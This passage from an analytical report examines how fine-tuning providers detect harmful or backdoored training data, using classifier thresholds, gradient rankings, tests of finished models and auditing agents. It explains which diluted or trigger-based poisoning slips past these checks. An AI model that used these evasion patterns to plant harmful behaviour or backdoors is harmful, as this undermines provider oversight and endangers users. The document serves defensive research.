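*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a company's report on its own moderation model, sorts false flags by cause. Some clean responses are close to a policy boundary, such as a defensive explanation of a type of software attack. Others innocently use a word that can have a violent or criminal meaning, such as "shoot" in a conversation about photography. In other cases, the classifier relies mostly on the prompt rather than the response.

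The last kind matters for fine-tuning data because refusals of harmful requests are safe, useful examples. A classifier that judged by the prompt would delete them. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe response. The first version of their model classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the model could score well without using much of the response. A second round of training on examples designed to correct this shortcut removed 38% of the false flags on six public tests.

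This weakness is smaller in some classifiers than in others. When Jiao and colleagues added about 100 refusals of harmful requests to their files, WildGuard's average score fell only from 0.827 to 0.817 and Llama Guard's from 0.782 to 0.766.

### Rejecting the job on any flag

A provider that rejects every file containing a flagged example will let very little harm through. If moderation catches 90% of harmful examples and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all five harmful examples in a file is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But a clean file of N examples passes only if none of them is falsely flagged, and with a 1% false-flag rate the probability of that is 0.99^N.

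| Clean examples in the file | Rejected on any flag | Rejected if more than 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 0.1% |
| 5,000 | practically all | practically none |

Suppose a provider rejects any file with a flagged example. To wrongly reject only 5% of clean files of 5,000 examples, the classifier would need a false-flag rate of about one in 100,000. The measured rates on general text are all far higher, so the rule is workable only if a person checks the flags before the provider rejects anything.

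### Rejecting above a set share of flags

A limit on the share of flagged examples avoids most of those false rejections. With the illustrative rates, the expected share is

0.01 + 0.89f,

where f is the harmful fraction. A 2% limit therefore corresponds to a harmful fraction of about 1.1%. That is 56 harmful examples in a file of 5,000 and about 1,120 in a file of 100,000.

The rule would reject a file of 100 examples, five of them harmful, more than 99% of the time. It would almost never reject a file of 5,000 with 25 harmful examples, because the expected 72 flags are well below the limit of 100. If the damage depends on the number of harmful examples, the rule accepts the more dangerous of the two files.

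Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because clean files also contain examples that are falsely flagged. With a 1% limit, the provider would reject about half of all large clean files. The false-flag rate also varies from customer to customer. A 2% limit would reject nearly every large clean file from a field with a false-flag rate of 3%, but would be far too lenient for mathematics files, where the rate is close to zero.

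The provider also cannot replace the percentage with a fixed number of flags. A clean file of 100,000 examples produces about 1,000 flags, so any limit low enough to protect the model would exclude all large files. A count limit makes sense only for examples that a person has confirmed as harmful. The provider can then divide the confirmed number by the catch rate to estimate how many harmful examples the file contained. For example, nine confirmed examples at a 90% catch rate suggest about ten in total.

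A provider can measure the classifier's catch rate by mixing known harmful examples into a test copy of the file and counting how many it flags. With about 400 of them, the provider could estimate a 90% catch rate to within three percentage points, though only for the kinds of harm included. Reading unflagged examples at random would work poorly, because the classifier misses only about two harmful examples in the file of 100,000, and a sample of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including either.

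### Deleting flagged examples and training on the rest

Deleting flagged examples is the mildest response. An honest customer loses about 1% of the clean examples, 50 in a file of 5,000, and still gets a model. But a clinic or a security company will disproportionately lose examples from the subjects it most wants the model to learn.

The harmful examples that the classifier misses stay in the file. The table gives their expected number at three catch rates: the illustrative 90%, and GPT-4o's 74% and WildGuard's 47% on ToxicChat.

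| Harmful examples before | Left at 90% | Left at 74% | Left at 47% | Chance that none are left at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 59% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 7% |
| 100 | 10 | 26 | 53 | 0.003% |

Deleting flagged examples removes a proportion of the harmful ones, but the damage depends on how many remain. If a dataset contains 100 harmful examples, a classifier that catches 90% of them leaves ten, and five were enough to remove nearly all of Llama's refusals in a small fine-tuning job. To leave fewer than five, the classifier would have to catch more than 95%.

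A second classifier probably wouldn't cut the number from ten to one. That would require its errors to be unrelated to those of the first, and an example that one classifier labels harmless is likely to get the same label from another.

The harmful examples that a classifier misses might also do less damage than the ones it removes, if it catches the worst first. Hu and colleagues tested this by filtering their mixtures of dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples before training. The table gives attack success rates for the three kinds of harmful example they used. One of these, the obedient-assistant kind, has no overtly harmful content.

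| Filter | Direct answers | Milder conversations | Obedient assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Hu and colleagues' ranking | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard removed nearly all the damage from direct answers, where the harm is obvious, but less than a third of the damage from the obedient-assistant examples, and the ones it missed were still dangerous. Results for the obedient-assistant examples varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points for Llama Guard and 14 for OpenAI's tool, so it is uncertain which tool did better on them. The five-point rise for OpenAI's tool on the milder conversations could easily be chance, since the test has only 100 prompts.

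A provider can't predict a model's safety from the filter's catch rate alone, because the clean examples in the file also affect the outcome. When the team repeated the direct-answer test with other clean data, the attack success rate after OpenAI's filter was 52% with school mathematics and 98% with an easy set of science questions.

### Ranking examples by their effect on safety

A classifier judges whether an example looks harmful, which is only a substitute for what the provider wants to know. A more direct measure is how much safer the finished model would be without it. For an example x, Hu and colleagues define this as

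score(x) = safety after training without x − safety after training with x.

Computing it exactly would take a separate training run for every example. The gradient score that GradShield uses to choose what to delete approximates it in one pass over the data. That pass takes about as long as one epoch of training, so it adds about 25% to the training time of a four-epoch job. The system trains on the full file first and computes the scores only if the resulting model fails its safety test. If repeated filtering can't produce a model that is both safe and useful, the system rejects the job.

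A gradient-based ranking can be better than a classifier for choosing which examples to delete, even when it is worse at recognising harm. Jiao and colleagues compared the classifier WildGuard with LESS, which measures how closely an example's gradient matches the gradients of known unsafe examples. For each method, they deleted the 30 examples it ranked most suspicious from each file, retrained, and measured how often the new model gave answers with the worst safety grade. WildGuard was better at ranking harmful examples on average, but the models trained after LESS's deletions gave fewer of these answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about eight percentage points on average. Some of the examples LESS removed may have influenced the model more than those that looked most harmful.

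The individual results are noisy. On ToxicChat, Llama 3.1 8B gave worst-grade answers to 32% of prompts after training on only clean data, but to 23% after training on the LESS-filtered file, which must still have contained at least 67 unsafe examples. The consistency across nine comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

Pan and colleagues combine both approaches. Llama Guard selects fewer than 200 candidates from more than 40,000 examples, and people check them. The confirmed examples then serve as the reference for a gradient ranking of the whole file. On ToxicChat, this placed 53% of the unsafe examples in the top 100, compared with 47% for WildGuard alone. On XSTest-Response, WildGuard was slightly better.

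These methods depend on good reference examples. Jiao and colleagues took theirs from the same datasets as the hidden unsafe examples, an advantage a provider would not normally have. When they used the trained model's own unsafe answers as the reference instead, LESS's score on XSTest-Response fell from 0.724 to 0.006 for one small model, no better than a random ranking.

Refusals of harmful requests also make harmful examples harder to detect. The simplest method in the comparison, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of two examples are, scored 0.989 with Llama 3.1 8B on files without refusals and 0.585 on files with them. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with a harmful example, and deleting it would remove some of the file's protection.

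Some researchers look for risky examples in data with no openly harmful content. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scores examples using the model's internal states, and *DataShield* (2026) found that this method and its own similar one preserved safety better than the alternatives. *DataShield* deletes the riskiest 20% of every file, or 2,000 examples in 10,000, so an honest customer loses twenty times as much data as with the illustrative classifier. The paper also found that training on all of Alpaca caused no obvious loss of safety in a Llama 3 model but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. An example's risk therefore depends on the model, so a provider would have to rank the examples again for each model it offers.

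Computation may be less of an obstacle. For Llama 3.1 8B and about 10,000 examples, LESS took nine hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 24 for the fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simpler methods based on directions in the model's internal states filtered about as well with roughly a tenth of the computation. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) builds such a direction from 150 prompts that bring out a known unwanted behaviour. Deleting the examples closest to this direction left mathematics and instruction-following scores unchanged. But an auditor can only build the direction after discovering the behaviour, so the method is better suited to tracing a known fault than to screening a new file.

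### Harm from combinations of examples

Judging examples one at a time misses harm that arises only from their combination, as in *Homeopathic Learning*. When examples are ranked by their effect on safety, the exact score does depend on the rest of the file, because it compares models trained with and without each example. But that score can be misleading when harmful examples duplicate one another. If a file has 100 and five would be enough to cause the harm, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing gradients on the original model, before it has learned from any harmful example. Their practical score therefore does not depend on the rest of the file, and neither does a classifier's.

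Hu and colleagues' score also measures safety with ordinary harmful prompts, so an example that affects only the model's responses to prompts with a trigger might barely change it. They explicitly exclude backdoors from their method's scope.

Testing combinations of examples directly is impractical. A file of 5,000 examples contains about 12.5 million pairs, and the combinations in *Homeopathic Learning* involved hundreds or thousands of examples. A provider can readily test only the complete file, by training a model on it and examining the result.

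## What fine-tuning providers check, before and after training

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a customer's model after training, before the customer can use it. A few harmful examples can be almost impossible to find among 100,000, but the resulting drop in refusals may be obvious after a handful of test prompts. Neither company publishes the scores a model needs to pass, and a test with ordinary prompts is likely to miss behaviour that depends on a trigger.

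### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its deprecations page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide listed three sizes of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning on text, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. The smallest GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are due to shut down on October 23, which would leave two sizes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for the service's last months. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so some will still be in use after the service that checked them has closed.

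Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 as the models its checks covered. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed models including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several from Amazon's own Nova and Titan families. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku both date from 2024. Their age somewhat limits the harm they could do if they lost their refusals, because they are less capable than newer models.

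### What the providers disclose

As of June 2026, OpenAI assessed each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category had its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which categories were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page, also from June, all fine-tuned models go through safety checks. The documentation does not give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

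OpenAI also rejects some training files before training starts, and customers have complained that they can't tell why. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected files for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini as unsafe, although the customer considered the content clean. In another undated thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that GPT-4.1 mini failed after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. These are individual complaints, but the second suggests that whether a model passes can depend on when the customer submits the job.

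In November 2025, Microsoft described checks at both stages. Before training, it checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any harmful content exceeds a set severity level, the training job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful content is above an acceptable level, the customer cannot deploy the model. In either case, Microsoft names the categories that caused the failure. Customers cannot change the severity level or the acceptable rate, and Microsoft does not publish them.

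If one sufficiently severe example is enough to stop a job, a severity limit doesn't become more lenient as the file grows, whereas a maximum share of flagged examples allows more of them in a larger file. Microsoft's description doesn't make clear whether one example is enough. Its four categories may also miss some harmful answers, since a model could explain how to commit fraud without producing violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. OpenAI's list covers such answers under illicit advice.

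AWS also monitors models in use. According to its *Abuse detection* page in April 2026, automated classifiers check users' inputs and models' answers, and may cover fine-tuned models. No test before release is guaranteed to find a triggered behaviour. Monitoring could catch one when somebody first triggers it, but by then the model has already given a harmful answer.

### OpenAI's checks in 2024

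Bowen and colleagues also ran the files they had used on 24 open-weight models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained four GPT models for five epochs and recorded which jobs OpenAI stopped. The table shows the two models that OpenAI checked after training.

| Training file | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only, control for harmful answers | Blocked after training | Passed |
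| 0.5–2% harmful answers | All four blocked after training | All four blocked after training |
| Book passages only, control for political bias | Blocked after training | Blocked after training |
| 0.5–1.5% politically biased answers | All three blocked after training | All three passed |
| 2% politically biased answers | Blocked before training | Passed |
| 0–2% vulnerable code, rest safe code | All five passed | All five passed |

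The check on training data stopped only one of these jobs, whose file contained 100 biased answers about Joe Biden. Files with 100 openly harmful answers passed. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI blocks a file only when enough of it looks harmful, and that a stricter limit would reject too many files from honest customers.

For GPT-4o mini, the check on the finished model blocked every job with harmful answers, but it also blocked three of the four trained only on book passages. These results therefore don't show whether the check responded to the harmful examples. The GPT-4o results are better evidence. Of the ten jobs based on book passages, OpenAI blocked all four with harmful answers and one of the other six. Five blocks chosen at random would include all four harmful jobs about one time in 42.

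Oddly, GPT-4o passed with biased answers in the file, even though its bias score came close to the maximum, but failed a run on book passages alone. The clean runs may have weakened its refusals to near the threshold, so that chance decided the result. The researchers couldn't test this because OpenAI disabled the blocked models before their harmfulness could be measured.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no check after training. OpenAI blocked none of their fine-tuning jobs, and the harmful answers in the training data made both models moderately harmful. GPT-4 did have a check on its training data, but that check alone did not protect it from files that were up to 2% harmful. OpenAI had not published full details of either check, so Bowen and colleagues inferred which models had them from their own runs and earlier research. They also found a case that the checks missed.

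### Why testing the finished model suits diluted data

A small share of harmful examples in a file can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a test by Lee and colleagues, a Llama model fine-tuned on 100 examples, five of them harmful, gave unsafe answers to at least 78% of test prompts. Trying just two of those prompts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer.

A smaller loss of safety takes more prompts to detect. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful test prompts. The chance that it refuses all n prompts in a test is 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 prompts. A test of that length therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. For a compliance rate q, the number of prompts needed is

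n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q),

rounded up. When q is small, this is about 3 ÷ q.

| Harmful prompts the model complies with | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula includes neither the dataset size nor the number of harmful examples. If a file of 100,000 examples contained 20 harmful ones, a reviewer would have to read 13,900 at random for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If training on those 20 made the model comply with half of all harmful prompts, testing it with five such prompts would give at least a 95% chance of seeing it comply.

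But a single harmful answer doesn't show that fine-tuning did any damage. Lee and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 4–5% of prompts before they trained it, so a 59-prompt test that allowed no harmful answers would have failed the original model more than 90% of the time. A provider has to allow some harmful answers, which means it needs a longer test. If it used 330 prompts, as many as Qi and colleagues wrote, and blocked any model that complied with more than 16 of them (about 5%), a model with a true compliance rate of 2% would fail less than one time in 1,000, and a model with a true rate of 10% would almost always fail. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail about half the time.

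Testing each category separately takes more prompts and produces more false alarms. If the damage might be confined to one of OpenAI's 13 categories, a tester needs 59 prompts in each, or 767 in all, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant response from a model that complies with 5% of the prompts in that category. If each category's test wrongly failed 1% of sound models and the errors were independent, 12% of sound models would fail at least one test.

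A test of the finished model also catches damage from benign fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one epoch, 31.8% of its answers to harmful prompts received the worst grade. A provider would presumably want to block that model even though the training file contained no harmful examples. It would be difficult to give the customer useful feedback, because a list of failed categories is little help when the file has nothing harmful to remove.

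### Behaviour tied to an unknown trigger

This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts can bring out the behaviour. One of Souly and colleagues' Llama models complied with 96% of harmful questions that contained its trigger and refused every one that did not. If the test prompts lack the trigger, q is zero, and so is the chance of seeing a harmful answer, however many prompts the provider uses. Guessing won't help much, because almost any phrase could be the trigger.

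The vulnerable-code runs may be an example. GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of the triggered behaviour from the file with 2% vulnerable code and passed OpenAI's check. However, OpenAI may not have tested for insecure code, so the model might have passed even if the test had included the trigger.

A provider can improve its tests by making the prompts resemble the customer's data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code. The model misbehaved on fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but on 22.3% when the questions included a coding instruction. A provider that noticed the code in the file could add coding instructions to its test prompts. A provider still has to decide which features of a file to reproduce in its prompts, and researchers have begun to use AI agents for this.

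### Agents that examine both the data and the model

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini describe an auditing agent they built, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in the main tests, can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run Python code. It can also run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to something it found in the file.

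The researchers tested the agent on eight models produced by attacks from earlier research and five produced by benign fine-tuning. They chose attacks whose harmful purpose was hard to see in any single training example. Each version of the agent audited each model 20 times, so each version ran 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that scored above the cut-off for each of three false-alarm rates.

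| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the 330 prompts as written | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples, question models, run adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus file summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

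The agent did much better when it could both read the training data and test the model than when it could do only one, because it used the data to decide what to test. In a backdoored job, it found the trigger in the training data and confirmed that the model gave harmful answers when a prompt began with that trigger. With all its tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught every attack at least once. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the training data contained only numbers.

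The eight files included the diluted one, in which OpenAI's moderation tool had missed ten planted examples among 990 ordinary ones. An agent that read 20 lines at random would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. When the agent could ask for a summary, copies of a cheaper model read the file in chunks of 100 examples and reported anything suspicious, which led the agent to the planted examples. This is a form of per-example screening, but the summarising model looks for signs of an attack and can compare examples within each chunk.

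The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, is uncertain because it relies on a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. Raising the cut-off enough to avoid that false alarm reduced detection to 6.2%. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the 100 audits covered only five models and a provider's customers are far more varied.

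Some of the false alarms were partly right. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it believed the data contained false medical information. With more tools, an agent gets better at finding both small weaknesses in harmless models and serious ones in attacked models. The researchers acknowledge that a strong enough auditor could get harmful answers out of a benign model.

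Even a 1% false-alarm rate would burden a provider. At the measured rates, if ten of 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 benign jobs, so roughly one alarm in 19 would be correct. A person would have to review the alarms before the provider blocked anyone, and several attacks would still get through.

Running more audits of the same job can help. In another version, the agent read the results of ten earlier audits before investigating. Using only the training examples and the two models' answers to its questions, it detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The team failed to distract the agent with misleading training examples, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

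### Cost, delay and privacy

A check on the training data can reject a job before anyone has paid for training. A test of the finished model comes only after the training run, which OpenAI's August 2026 guide says takes from several minutes to hours on its service. A customer whose model fails has to change the data and train again. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail at either stage, so it bears the cost of training the models that fail the test.

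A simple audit by Egler and colleagues' agent took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in their study cost $120. The ten-audit version would presumably cost about $10 or more, but still less than a tenth of the average job's cost if the final investigation is short. For small jobs, an audit can cost more than the training. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a job that cost less than $0.20, so a $1 audit would have cost more than five times as much.

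Testing a finished model with standard prompts is the most private option, since nobody has to read the customer's data. Microsoft runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's Azure service. It stores no training data for these evaluations and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers' data, but the verdict alone would be of little use if a customer disputed it or if Microsoft wanted to investigate a series of failures.

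Auditing agents need access to the training file because it contains the clues to a trigger. If the agent runs on another company's model, as it did when Claude audited OpenAI's models, that company must also receive the customer's data. A hospital or law firm might object to this more than to an automated classifier run by its own provider.

Monitoring a deployed model affects its users as well as the customer who trained it. AWS said in April 2026 that its abuse detection was fully automated and involved no human review. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page allowed inputs and outputs to be stored or reviewed in limited circumstances, and retained for up to 30 days for some models.
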